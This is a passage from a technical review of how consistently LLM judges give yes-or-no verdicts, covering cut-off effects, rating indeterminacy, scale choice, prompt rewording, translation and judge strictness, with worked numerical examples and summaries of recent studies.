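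Stable overall results are less reassuring for anyone who depends on a single verdict. In the geometry exam, the share of students who met each criterion was almost the same in all four runs. But small changes across 28 criteria added up for individual students, and only 49% received the same total mark every time.

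## How the two-option format affects consistency

On the geometry exam, the judge was least consistent about whether a written argument was sufficient. Sufficiency comes in degrees, as do faithfulness, safety and most other qualities that binary judges assess. A judge that can only answer yes or no must apply a cutoff, and texts near the cutoff are the most likely to get different verdicts on different runs.

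### The cut-off

Suppose a judge gives a summary an internal score from 0 to 10 for faithfulness and passes the summary if that score is at least 6. Suppose also that the internal score varies between runs, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5, so about two-thirds of runs fall within half a point of the average. The table compares the judge's yes-or-no verdicts with the scores it would give if it instead rounded the internal score to a whole number.

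| Summary | Average impression | Chance of a pass | Two runs give opposite verdicts | Two runs give different scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.2 | 66% | 45% | 50% |
| B | 5.8 | 34% | 45% | 50% |
| C | 8.0 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 48% |

Summaries A and B are almost equally good, but A usually passes and B usually fails. For each summary, two runs of the judge give opposite verdicts 45% of the time. If the judge runs once on each, there is a 12% chance that it fails A and passes B, even though A is the better summary. The judge's assessment of summary C varies just as much between runs, but C is so far above the cut-off for passing that the verdict almost never changes.

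On every summary, including C, about half of all pairs of runs give different whole-number scores. Most of these differences are a single point, whereas a changed verdict turns a pass into a fail. Yes-or-no verdicts therefore look more consistent when the measure is exact agreement, especially for texts like C, while scores look more consistent when the measure accounts for the size of a disagreement.

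The rate of disagreement depends on how many texts lie near the cut-off. If the average impressions were spread evenly from 0 to 10, two runs of this judge would give opposite verdicts on about 6% of texts. If they all lay between 5 and 7, the runs would disagree on about 27%, even though the judge's impressions would be just as steady. A judge that seems reliable on a mixture of excellent and terrible answers may therefore be unreliable when all the answers are similar in quality, as they often are when developers compare two versions of one model.

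A language model may answer yes or no without first forming a numerical impression and comparing it with a cut-off, so this account is only a simplification. Some systems do use an explicit cut-off, though. Kumar and colleagues' stereotype study used one for long-form writing, and the labels that changed clustered near it.

Jo, Kim and Hee (2026), in *Change the Number, Change the Answer*, show how small shifts in score can change a text's category. They had five models score texts for political leaning, sentiment and toxicity on 16 different scales, converted every score to a range from 0 to 1, and divided that range into three equal categories. Changing one feature of the scale, such as the number of points, moved a score by about 0.10 on average, and about 20% of texts changed category. In their example, a text that moves from 0.30 to 0.36 goes from "not toxic" to "moderately toxic", but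 one that moves from 0.70 to 0.95 stays in the top category. These shifts came from changing the scale rather than repeating the same prompt, but in either case a small shift across a boundary changes the category.

If the judge gives a score instead of a verdict, someone who has to decide whether to publish or block the text still needs a cut-off. But the scores show which texts are close to the cut-off, so that a person can check them. Someone who only wants to compare the average quality of two systems can use the scores without a cut-off.

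### When both answers are reasonable

In the example above, the cut-off stays at 6, but for many real questions nobody has settled where it should be. Raters can reasonably disagree about whether a long answer is helpful, or whether a remark is toxic when its meaning depends on the culture it comes from. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for cases in which a rater could consider more than one answer correct.

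Most rating tasks use forced choice, where the rater must select exactly one answer. Guerdan and colleagues propose response sets, in which the rater selects every answer that seems reasonable. A yes-or-no question has three possible response sets: only yes, only no, or both. Under forced choice, a rater who would select both must pick one, and the pick is partly arbitrary.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), separates three influences on the answers that a group of raters gives about one item. Interpretation determines which response set each rater would settle on after careful reading. Error changes some of those sets, for example when a rater overlooks a good reason to answer no. Forced choice then turns each set into a single answer. In matrix form:

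O = F(Eθ)

θ gives the share of raters who would settle on each response set. For each of those sets, E gives the probabilities that raters report it correctly or report a different one by mistake. F gives the probability of each forced-choice answer for each reported set, and O is the final split between yes and no.

Suppose 60% of raters would settle on "only yes", 10% on "only no" and 30% on "both". A tenth of the "both" raters overlook the case for no and report "only yes", so the reported shares become 63%, 10% and 27%. If the remaining "both" raters answer yes one time in three, forced choice produces 63 + 9 = 72% yes and 10 + 18 = 28% no. Another group, in which 72% accept only yes and 28% accept only no, would produce the same split, so forced-choice answers alone cannot distinguish the two groups. Yet only 10% of the first group think yes is wrong, compared with 28% of the second.

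Guerdan and colleagues developed this analysis to compare judges with groups of people, but it also helps explain why a single judge gives different verdicts on repeated runs. A judge might rate both answers as reasonable every time, so its assessment is stable. If it then picks one at random, its yes-probability is 0.5 and two runs differ half the time. If it always answers no in such cases, its verdicts are consistent, but they will differ from those of any judge that always answers yes.

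Judges resolve doubt differently. Guerdan and colleagues gave each judge both forced-choice and response-set prompts, sampled ten answers per item, and estimated how often a judge that chose the negative answer under forced choice would also accept the positive one. For summaries in SummEval, judges that chose "not fluent" would also accept "fluent" an estimated 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the judge.

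The first version of the paper had five commercial models judge toxicity in Civil Comments, a dataset of reader comments on news sites. The final version covers nine commercial models and 11 rating tasks. It compares the standard way of selecting a judge, which uses agreement with forced-choice ratings, with one that uses response sets. The standard approach selected judges that performed as much as 31% worse at practical jobs, such as making the same decisions as people about which outputs to block, or estimating how many outputs are toxic.

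The 31% is a worst case, and it depends partly on assumptions. The human data contained only forced-choice answers, so Guerdan and colleagues simulated the human response sets over a range of plausible values. Response sets may well make a judge's answers more repeatable on ambiguous texts, but the experiments tested how to select a judge, not how repeatable its answers are.

Guerdan and colleagues recommend adding, where possible, a clearly defined "maybe" option for cases in which yes and no are both reasonable. A judge whose assessment of an ambiguous text is stable could then give the same answer every time. The cut-off effect would remain, because there would be one boundary between yes and maybe and another between maybe and no. But the verdict on a text near either boundary would usually switch between neighbouring answers instead of between yes and no.

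### Comparisons of rating scales

The most direct test of the format is to have the same judge rate the same texts on different scales. Lee, Hong and Thorne (2024), in *Evaluating the Consistency of LLM Evaluators*, did this with GPT-3.5-Turbo and four small open models (Llama-2-Chat, Tulu-2-DPO, Zephyr and Mistral-Instruct). The judges rated texts for harmlessness, helpfulness, factuality and conciseness, with 1,000 texts for each criterion. The four scales were 1 to 5, 1 to 10, a five-step Likert scale from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", and yes or no. Each judge rated each text five times on each scale at temperature 1.

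Self-agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, was generally lower on the yes-or-no and Likert scales than on the two numerical scales. Mistral was the exception, with high self-agreement on every scale. A judge's yes-or-no verdicts also matched its 1-to-10 scores poorly on all four criteria.

This is evidence against the binary format, but the result could come from using words instead of numbers. The Likert scale also lowered self-agreement, and the number of options can't explain that drop because it had five options, just like the 1-to-5 scale.

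Alpha also treats the formats differently, because it counts a one-point difference between scores as a small disagreement and a changed verdict as a complete one. The judge in the worked example, with texts spread evenly from 0 to 10, would have an alpha of about 0.96 for its whole-number scores and 0.88 for its verdicts, even though both come from the same impressions. The poor match between yes-or-no verdicts and 1-to-10 scores is hard to interpret, since even a perfectly consistent judge would give the same "yes" to texts it scored 7 and 10.

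The models in that study are now several generations old, and newer comparisons have left out the binary scale. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100, using six models and 12 human raters. Agreement between the average human score and the average model score was highest on the 0–5 scale, with an intraclass correlation of 0.853, followed by 0.840 for 0–100 and 0.805 for 0–10. An intraclass correlation reaches 1 only when the two sets of scores match exactly. Agreement did not consistently rise or fall as the scales got longer. The results are also weak evidence about the effect of the number of options, because Li and colleagues allowed fractional scores on every scale.

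*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) compared 3-, 5- and 7-point scales for rating dialogue. Moving from three points to five raised reliability slightly, for example from 0.90 to 0.95 for coherence, but moving to seven brought no consistent gain. Jo and colleagues' shortest scale also had three points, so none of these newer studies can show whether a yes-or-no question makes a current model less consistent than a numerical scale does. The small gain from three points to five is some reason to expect two points to do worse, but only if the trend continues below three.

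In Li and colleagues' results, the task affected consistency much more than the scale did. When the same model scored the same texts on all three scales, the intraclass correlation averaged 0.949 on ToxiGen, a toxicity benchmark, but only 0.740 on MT-Bench, where the judges rated the quality of open-ended answers. The six models also agreed with each other more on toxicity. On the 0–5 scale, the reliability of their average score was 0.963 on ToxiGen, but 0.632 on MT-Bench and 0.573 on SummEval. The human panel's reliability was about 0.9 or higher on all three benchmarks, so it was possible to answer the questions consistently.

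### When binary verdicts are consistent

Binary verdicts can be very consistent when each question is narrow. In the benchmark *SLR-Eval* (2026), AI agents review proposed designs for software such as Linux and Kubernetes. The grading criteria come from the problems human experts raised, and the changes they agreed on, when reviewing the same proposals. For instance, the experts noticed that one Kubernetes proposal didn't specify whether one group of processes could start if another group in the same application could not. The judge only has to decide whether the agent's review satisfies each criterion.

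GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash each judged 39,698 combinations of a review and a criterion three times, giving nine judgments per combination. Two judgments on the same combination agreed 94.1% of the time on average, and all nine agreed on 85.8% of combinations. Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement for more than two raters, was 0.836. The published figures imply that about a quarter of the judgments were "satisfied", so agreement was not high simply because nearly every verdict was the same.

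These figures combine how often each model agreed with itself and how often different models agreed with each other. Nine judgments form 36 pairs, 27 of which compare different models. Even if each model had repeated itself perfectly, different models would have had to agree about 92% of the time to produce the overall average. That is strong agreement, since different models normally have more reasons to disagree than two runs of one model.

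*SLR-Eval* also reports results with three labels instead of two, separating reviews that contradict a criterion from those that merely fail to satisfy it. With three labels, pairwise agreement is slightly lower, at 92.3%, and kappa is 0.819. The two-label figures appear to come from merging labels in the same judgments, and merging can never reduce raw agreement, so the difference doesn't show that judges are more consistent when offered two options.

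Other studies that used separate binary criteria found much lower agreement. *Autorubric* (2026) compared the verdicts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on answers from three AI research systems. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five models decide whether replies in medical conversations met physician-written criteria from the HealthBench benchmark.

| Study | Judges | Pairwise agreement | Chance-corrected agreement |
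|---|---|---|---|
| *SLR-Eval* | Three models, three runs each | 94.1% | 0.836 (Fleiss' kappa) |
| *Autorubric* | Two models | 78.5% | 0.532 (Cohen's kappa) |
| Han and Kim, HealthBench | Five models | not reported | 0.375 (Krippendorff's alpha) |

All three studies used binary verdicts, so the format alone cannot explain the differences between them. The age of the models cannot fully explain them either, because Han and Kim's panel also included Claude Opus 5.5. But the panel contained smaller models too, and most ran with little or no reasoning, which may account for part of the gap.

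The cut-off effect may explain some of the variation in kappa within *Autorubric*. Kappa was highest (0.654) for answers from Grok 3, clearly the weakest of the three systems, and lowest (0.398) for answers from Gemini DeepResearch, the best. A poor answer may miss a criterion completely, while a good one often addresses it in part, and the judge then has to decide whether that is enough.

### Vague questions

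A vague question makes the cut-off effect worse because the cut-off itself can move between runs. In the worked example, the cut-off is always 6. Suppose instead that it varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1. If the texts are spread evenly over the scale, the share that get opposite verdicts from two runs rises from about 6% to about 13%. Even summary C, with an average impression of 8, now fails in about 4% of runs. On this account, vagueness and the two-option format together cause the inconsistency, because vagueness adds doubt that the format turns into opposite verdicts.

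The best evidence on vagueness comes from studies that, like the geometry exam, keep the format the same and vary the question. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) used pass-or-fail criteria for explanations of software failures. The three LLM judges were nearly unanimous on criteria about the cause of the failure and how to fix it. Human raters found brevity the hardest criterion to judge, and the LLM judges agreed with them on it only about 58% of the time. The LLM judges passed about 90% of explanations for brevity, while the humans passed 58%, which suggests that they used different cutoffs.

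*Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal* (2026) reports that models and people disagreed most on checklist questions with conditions such as "for all models tested", an unclear scope, or broad concepts without guidance. The models often found the relevant passage but were inconsistent in deciding whether it fully satisfied the criterion. For example, a question about whether a paper reports something "for all models" is difficult to answer with only a yes or a no when the paper does so for most of them.

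Clearer questions sometimes make verdicts more consistent, as expected if vagueness is a cause of inconsistency. Lee, Hong and Thorne tested each criterion with no definition, a short one and a paragraph-long one. Self-agreement tended to rise with longer definitions, although the pattern was not clear-cut. Han and Kim had a model rewrite the parts of the instructions on which the judges disagreed most, which raised inter-judge alpha by 0.069 for SummEval's 1-to-5 ratings. Rewriting other parts in the same way did little, so the gain came from clarifying the disputed ones. But the same procedure had no detectable effect on HealthBench's binary criteria, and it did not bring the judges closer to human ratings on either benchmark.

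Jo and colleagues also found that detailed rubrics did not reduce the change in scores between scales. They had expected rubrics to reduce it if underspecified criteria were the cause. Some of the inconsistency therefore seems to arise when a model converts its judgment into an answer on a particular scale.

### Splitting a broad question into narrow ones

Developers often split vague questions into more specific ones. They might replace a question about whether a medical reply is good with separate questions about whether it mentions a particular risk, gives the correct dose and recommends seeing a doctor. Each question still has a cut-off, but most replies should fall clearly on one side of it.

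Writing such questions takes work. For *SLR-Eval*, three AI agents extracted self-contained criteria from the expert discussions, and further model passes merged duplicates and checked that each criterion covered a single point and could be answered yes or no. Graduate-level researchers then reviewed 1,709 criteria, with two independent reviews for each, and changed or removed 412 (24%), including 96 that they split further. A list that a model generates without such checks may be less consistent.

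In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, the correlation between different judges' scores rose from 0.35 to 0.82 when a fixed checklist for each question replaced scores on a few abstract qualities. The paper attributes the gain to every judge evaluating the same criteria. However, the checklist allowed "partial" as well as "met" and "not met", so the format wasn't purely binary. The correlation also describes the judges' scores rather than their individual verdicts.

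Some of that improvement probably comes from combining many verdicts, because changed verdicts partly cancel out in a total, as they do in an average over a test set. Suppose a judge checks a response against 20 criteria, returning yes with probability 0.9 on 14 of them and 0.1 on the other six. Two runs will differ on 18% of the criteria on average, but if the verdicts vary independently, the overall share of criteria met has a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points.

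That benefit disappears if the total becomes another yes-or-no verdict. If the same response must meet at least 13 of the 20 criteria to pass, it passes about 72% of the time, and two runs give opposite overall verdicts about 40% of the time. Requiring every criterion has the same drawback as the integrity check in the previous section. The total is most useful as a score, as in *SLR-Eval*, which gives more important criteria more weight and averages the results.

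Splitting a criterion into parts also seems to help only when the judge gives each part a separate verdict. Han and Kim tested a version of the SummEval instructions that listed sub-criteria but still required one overall score, and inter-judge alpha fell slightly, from 0.577 to 0.556. Under Jo and colleagues' rubrics, the judge scored each part but then gave a holistic final score instead of one calculated from the part scores. In both cases the judge still had to weigh the parts itself, and its weighting could change each time.

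Separate verdicts don't guarantee better agreement, either. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compared judges' overall preferences between two responses with their preferences on 87 specific attributes. Judges agreed on about 90% of the attributes on which both had a stable preference. But when each judge read the responses only once, agreement was 76.5% on the attributes and 76.7% on the overall preference. It was 81.0% on a set of 20 attributes chosen partly because individual judges were consistent on them. Separate verdicts improved agreement only when judges could answer the specific questions consistently. These were pairwise verdicts, so the result may not apply to yes-or-no questions about a single text.

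Narrow criteria can also miss things that a broad question would include. If an agent in *SLR-Eval* points out a flaw that the original experts overlooked, no criterion covers it, so the agent receives neither credit nor a penalty, however consistently the judges apply the existing criteria.

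## Rewording, translation and the choice of criterion

Even a narrow question can be worded in several ways, and so can the text being judged. "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" seem to mean the same thing, and a refusal translated into French is still a refusal. A judge that responded only to meaning would give the same verdict whichever wording or language was used.

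In the cut-off example, rewording the judge's instructions mostly moves the cut-off, and rewording the text mostly moves the judge's impression of it. The judge's impression of summary A averaged 6.2, and A passed 66% of the time with a cut-off of 6. If a stricter-sounding question raises the cut-off to 6.5, A passes only 27% of the time. Summary C, which averaged 8.0, still passes almost every time.

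### Why reruns do not reveal the effect of wording

A judge's probability of answering yes depends on the exact wording of its input. Repeated runs of one prompt all sample from the same probability, so they can't show how rewording the prompt would change it.

Suppose a judge says yes to an item with probability p under one wording and q under another. One run on each wording gives opposite verdicts with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs on the same wording differ with probability 2p(1 − p) for the first and 2q(1 − q) for the second. Subtracting the average of these two rates leaves:

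extra disagreement caused by rewording = (p − q)²

If a judge returns "yes" 95% of the time under one wording and 10% of the time under another, reruns agree 90.5% of the time under the first wording and 82% under the second. Verdicts from different wordings agree only 14% of the time. Someone who used either wording alone would think the judge was fairly consistent.

Lowering the temperature can increase the effect of wording. Suppose rewording a prompt lowers the probability of a yes from 0.55 to 0.45. At temperature 1, two runs with different wordings disagree just one percentage point more often than two runs with the same wording. At temperature zero, where the judge always gives the more likely answer, the rewording reverses the verdict every time.

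*Reference-Guided Verdict* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2024) found this pattern in an early experiment. Three models judged 100 answers to questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions. Each judge compared an answer with a reference answer and returned "True" or "False" with a brief explanation. Verdicts were stable over five identical runs at temperature zero, although the explanations varied. Badshah and Sajjad then tried an open prompt that did not ask for an explanation, a detailed prompt that defined truth, and a prompt that allowed only "True" or "False". Mistral 7B changed 18% of its verdicts with the open prompt.

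Dropping the explanation and adding a definition change more than a prompt's wording, but the published open and true-or-false-only prompts differ by a single word. The second adds "only" to the instruction to choose "True" or "False". By majority vote, the three judges accepted 68 answers with the open prompt and 62 with the true-or-false-only prompt, while human annotators accepted 60. Agreement between the majority verdicts and the annotators' verdicts, measured by kappa, was 0.66 with the open prompt and 0.79 with the true-or-false-only prompt.

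*The Coin Flip Judge?* reports a similar result for pairwise verdicts. For each of ten questions, two judges compared a pair of responses 20 times under each of two prompts. The response a judge usually preferred changed with the prompt in 5 of the 20 combinations of judge and question. Wording alone may not explain all five changes, because one prompt also asked for step-by-step evaluation, and the majority can change by chance when a judge is almost evenly split.

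### Rewording the instructions

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) define a Judge Sensitivity Score, the share of items on which a judge gives the same verdict under two wordings of the instructions. A higher score therefore means less sensitivity. To separate the effect of wording from random variation, they also ran each wording twice and subtracted the judge's agreement with itself from the score. The expected size of the difference is the average over items of (p − q)², where p and q are the probabilities of a "yes" under the two wordings.

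The benchmark has 880 items and covers 25 judges. In its yes-or-no task, which uses 250 items from TruthfulQA, the judges decide whether a statement is factually correct. The table gives results for some of the judges, almost all at temperature zero.

| Judge, factual yes-or-no questions | Same instructions repeated | Instructions reworded | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 99.2% | 98.0% | −1.2 |
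| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.2% | 97.6% | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 95.2% | −4.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 99.8% | 88.4% | −11.4 |
| Magistral Small | 94.4% | 80.4% | −14.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, called directly | 100% | 95.6% | −4.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, inside an agent harness | 91.0% | 90.0% | −1.0 |

Llama 3.3 70B gave identical verdicts on reruns, but rewording changed about one verdict in 21. The two Haiku rows show how random variation can hide the effect of wording. The agent harness, software that sent the items in batches of fifty, lowered Haiku's agreement between reruns more than it lowered agreement between wordings, so the gap between the two shrank. For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues don't interpret results for judges whose reruns agree less than 90% of the time.

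The average loss on the factual questions was 5.7 percentage points across the 24 judges that met this standard. It was 18.1 points when judges rated the coherence of summaries from 1 to 5, but only 7.4 when Bellibatlu and colleagues converted those ratings to high or low. Much of the apparent advantage of binary verdicts therefore comes from the format, which does not record a change from a confident yes to a hesitant one.

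The factual result holds even when judges from the same company don't count as independent evidence. However, the benchmark includes no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked whether its forty pairs of instructions are equivalent. That check matters because the benchmark replaces an earlier version that Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew after review. One of the old instructions asked whether a response contained errors, which reversed the meaning of "yes", so a judge that answered both wordings correctly appeared to contradict itself.

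*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) found much larger effects. Five models judged replies in conversations using an original prompt and four rewordings, at a temperature just above zero. Fleiss' kappa across the five prompts, averaged over the models, was 0.39 both for whether a reply was interesting and for whether it was specific, 0.31 for whether it was understandable and 0.26 for its overall quality. Five runs of an unchanged prompt gave a kappa of 0.89. No yes-or-no criterion was the steadiest for every model. GPT-oss-120B had a kappa of 0.60 for "understandable" and 0.15 for "interesting", while Kimi-K2.5 had 0.15 for "understandable" and 0.55 for "interesting".

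Some of these rewordings may have changed the question. The criterion in one prompt is that a reply is understandable, and in another that it is "clear and easy to comprehend", which sounds like a higher standard. Human raters considered the prompts largely equivalent, and people who worked from different versions still agreed fairly well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.80. But Krippendorff's alpha for the human ratings was only 0.63, so the size of the gap between models and people is uncertain. The binary results are also hard to reconcile. The original prompt's verdict matched the majority verdict of the five prompts on 94.7% of items, but the reported rate of identical verdicts across prompts was only 0.32. These problems make the study weaker evidence for the size of the wording effect than for its existence.

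A judge that ignores its instructions could pass any test that only rewords them. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, therefore also tested whether verdicts change when they should. Four small commercial models read records of AI agents' actions and judged them safe or unsafe under a written policy. Some rewrites of the policy kept its meaning, for example by replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from" or moving the exceptions to the front. Three annotators checked that these rewrites were equivalent. Other rewrites made a strict policy lenient.

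Equivalent rewrites changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the rate for identical reruns, and moving the exceptions had the largest effect on three of the four models. Making the policy lenient changed 32–71%, almost all in the expected direction. These figures show a much stronger reaction to the change in meaning, although Weng and colleagues conclude that the judges react to both kinds of change with comparable strength. More worryingly, 18–43% of the verdicts changed by equivalent rewrites were on clear cases. Half the main sample was ambiguous, compared with about 10% of the source benchmark, so the share from clear cases would probably be higher in ordinary use.

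GPT-5.6 Sol, a larger model, did better, changing no more verdicts under the equivalent rewrites than under identical reruns. *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) changed the output format for another large model, Qwen3.5-397B, and had it reason before giving a verdict. The model still gave the same verdict on 92.0% of 299 conversations, though these verdicts were not binary and there was no identical rerun for comparison.

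Average scores can hide the effect of instructions, just as they can hide random variation. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts at temperature zero. When the instructions prioritized accuracy, the share of prompts with a changed outcome was 6.7 percentage points higher than in unchanged reruns, but the overall score barely moved. The share was 28.2 points higher than in unchanged reruns when the instructions asked for a verdict without reasoning and several other instructions were dropped. These changes deliberately altered the task, so the results are more relevant to comparing studies with different prompts than to harmless rewording.

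### Rewording and translating the text

In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues kept the instructions fixed and changed the text. Of their 356 queries, 300 sought advice or decisions in regulated areas, such as whether an applicant should get a credit card, and 56 concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar topics. GPT-4o-mini wrote the responses, and Google Translate translated each query and response from English into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi.

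The six judge models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Command-A, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B, GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B. Each answered six yes-or-no questions about whether a response refused the request, was safe, was helpful, explained its decision, gave enough warnings and handled cultural details appropriately.

The table compares each judge's verdicts across the six languages. Solving the alpha formula for expected disagreement gives the approximate share of the rarer label.

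| Judge | Criterion and topic | Agreement across languages | Alpha | Share of the rarer label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command-A | Refusal, advice | 99.9% | 0.00 | under 0.1% |
| Command-A | Safety, advice | 98.7% | 0.09 | under 1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Refusal, violence | 99.4% | 0.99 | at least 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Safety, advice | 80.0% | 0.58 | about 39% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Cultural sensitivity, violence | 77.0% | 0.02 | about 14% |
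| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Cultural sensitivity, violence | 58.5% | 0.17 | about 50% |

Command-A's alpha of 0.00 for refusal comes from skewed labels. Its figures are exactly what a single "yes" among 1,800 verdicts would produce. The result isn't evidence that Command-A is unreliable or that it can recognise a refusal, because the advice contained almost none. On violence, Llama gave both labels often and its verdicts still matched across languages, so its alpha of 0.99 is good evidence of consistency.

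The low alphas for cultural sensitivity reflect real reversals. Gemini gave opposite verdicts on about 41% of pairs of translations, and skewed labels can't produce raw agreement that low. Haiku also reversed its safety verdicts on advice for 20% of pairs. Command-A almost never changed its verdict, but its alpha is far lower than Haiku's, so ranking these judges by alpha alone would put it last.

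A refusal is easy to identify, even in translation, because the text usually states it plainly. On violence, every judge had an alpha of at least 0.86 for refusal. To assess cultural sensitivity, a judge has to decide which details matter and what counts as appropriate, and the instructions don't explain how to judge a response that simply refuses. Vishnubhotla and colleagues read a sample of Gemini's English and Hindi verdicts and found that Gemini sometimes took the criterion to be about the presence of cultural details and sometimes about stereotyping or discrimination.

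Missing content also caused reversals. In one case, GPT-4o-mini answered a request for a credit assessment with a single sentence predicting the applicant's score. Gemini judged the English response safe but its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings, which the English response also lacked. A human annotator agreed with the Hindi verdict.

GPT-4o-mini also wrote ten edited versions of each advice response, including some with stronger or weaker endorsements, a formal or conversational tone, the conclusion first or last, and shorter or longer text. Raw agreement on refusal stayed around 99% for every judge, with alphas of 0.63 to 0.82. On whether the response explained its decision, alpha was 0.24 to 0.47 across the edited versions, well below the 0.63 to 0.97 across languages.

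That drop overstates the judges' inconsistency. Cutting a response to one or two sentences can remove the explanation, and the verdict should then change. A more confident endorsement of a risky loan may also be less safe. The judges also ran at their default temperatures, without repeat runs on identical inputs, so some of the verdict changes across both edits and languages are random variation. Translation errors may have caused others.

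Different judges often disagreed about the same response, especially on advice. The next table gives their agreement on the English responses.

| Criterion | Advice: agreement | Advice: alpha | Violence: agreement | Violence: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95.5% | 0.90 |
| Helpfulness | 90.1% | 0.19 | 90.2% | 0.78 |
| Safety | 73.8% | −0.04 | 92.0% | 0.60 |
| Warnings | 82.2% | 0.13 | 80.6% | 0.52 |
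| Explanation | 77.1% | 0.54 | 77.2% | 0.52 |
| Cultural sensitivity | 85.4% | 0.19 | 53.8% | 0.03 |

The other languages show much the same pattern. (The published French and Farsi figures for advice are identical in every cell, probably because of a copying error.) The disagreement about the safety of advice may come from the instructions, whose examples of unsafe content include "advising on regulated domains where bad guidance can have negative consequences". Read literally, that covers nearly all the advice. Haiku labelled most of it unsafe for roughly this reason, while the other judges usually labelled it safe. Averaged over all languages, Haiku agreed with the others on safety 45% of the time, whereas the other five judges' averages were between 79% and 85%.

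### Agreement across many languages

In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) tested five judges on parallel texts in 25 languages, though no single task covered all 25. The tasks were question answering, mathematics, translation, summarization and dialogue. The instructions stayed in English. The judges either marked each answer correct or incorrect, or graded it from 1 to 5.

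Fu and Liu report an average Fleiss' kappa across languages of about 0.3, but the 25 published values for yes-or-no verdicts, one for each judge and task, average 0.24. Every answer was a human-written reference, so an ideal judge would have marked all of them correct. Kappa is a poor measure of consistency here because better judges give nearly every answer the same label, and kappa can then be low even when few verdicts differ. A judge's kappa and the share of answers it accepted together give a rough estimate of how often its verdicts on the same answer differed between two languages.

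| Judge and task | Answers accepted | Fleiss' kappa | Two languages differ on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, question answering | 97.7% | 0.14 | 4% |
| GPT-4o, summarization | 65.6% | 0.54 | 21% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, translation | 53.6% | 0.15 | 42% |

GPT-4o's kappa for summaries was the highest in the study, yet its verdicts changed between languages about five times as often as GPT-3.5's on question answering. The low average kappa therefore covers both judges that were nearly always right and judges that often contradicted themselves. Llama's result on translation is close to the 50% expected from coin tosses.

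Kappas were mostly higher for yes-or-no verdicts than for grades, whereas Lee, Hong and Thorne found the opposite with repeated runs. The choice of statistic could explain the difference, because Fleiss' kappa treats grades of 4 and 5 as a complete disagreement, and the alpha that Lee and colleagues used does not.

Later work also finds limited agreement across languages. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports kappas from 0.20 to 0.55 on six datasets before any attempt to improve the judge. Languages with little training text seem to be the hardest, and Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, also found less stable scores in them. In Fu and Liu's study, Cohen's kappa between English and Telugu verdicts on mathematics fell as low as 0.002. But the difficulty also depends on the question, since all the judges in Vishnubhotla and colleagues'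 study recognised refusals of violent requests consistently across six languages, including Telugu.

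## Why judges disagree with each other and with people

Two judges can disagree on identical input, with no rewording or translation, even if each gives the same verdict every time. One may have a higher threshold for passing a text, or the two may interpret the criterion differently. Their training may also have given them different biases.

### Lenient and strict judges

Suppose two judges in the cut-off example give each summary the same internal score from 0 to 10, and this score never varies between runs. The lenient judge passes summaries that score at least 5, and the strict judge passes those that score at least 7. The table shows their verdicts on 100 summaries with scores spread evenly from 0 to 10.

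| | Strict judge passes | Strict judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge passes | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Lenient judge fails | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The judges agree on 80 of the 100 summaries. The agreement expected by chance is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.50, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Each judge always repeats its own verdicts, so running them again would produce the same table. If all the summaries scored between 5 and 7, the judges would disagree on every one.

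Two equally lenient judges can have the same kappa as the pair in the table. If each passes 50 summaries, including 10 that the other fails, they also agree on 80% and have a kappa of 0.60. But they disagree ten times in each direction, so moving a cut-off would not remove the disagreements. In the table, all 20 disagreements are summaries that only the lenient judge passes, and giving both judges the same cut-off would remove them all. Kappa does not distinguish these cases, so it helps to count the disagreements in each direction as well.

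*Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) estimates strictness with a Rasch model, a statistical method from educational testing that assigns each rater a severity. The paper applies it to ratings of summaries from 1 to 5. For a yes-or-no verdict with yes-probability p, the model reduces to:

log(p / (1 − p)) = quality of the text − severity of the judge − severity of the criterion − threshold

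If one judge's severity is 2 higher than another's, a text that passes 73% of the time with the lenient judge passes only 27% of the time with the strict one. A text that passes 99.9% of the time with the lenient judge still passes 99.3% of the time with the strict one. Differences in severity therefore affect borderline texts most, as in the cut-off example.

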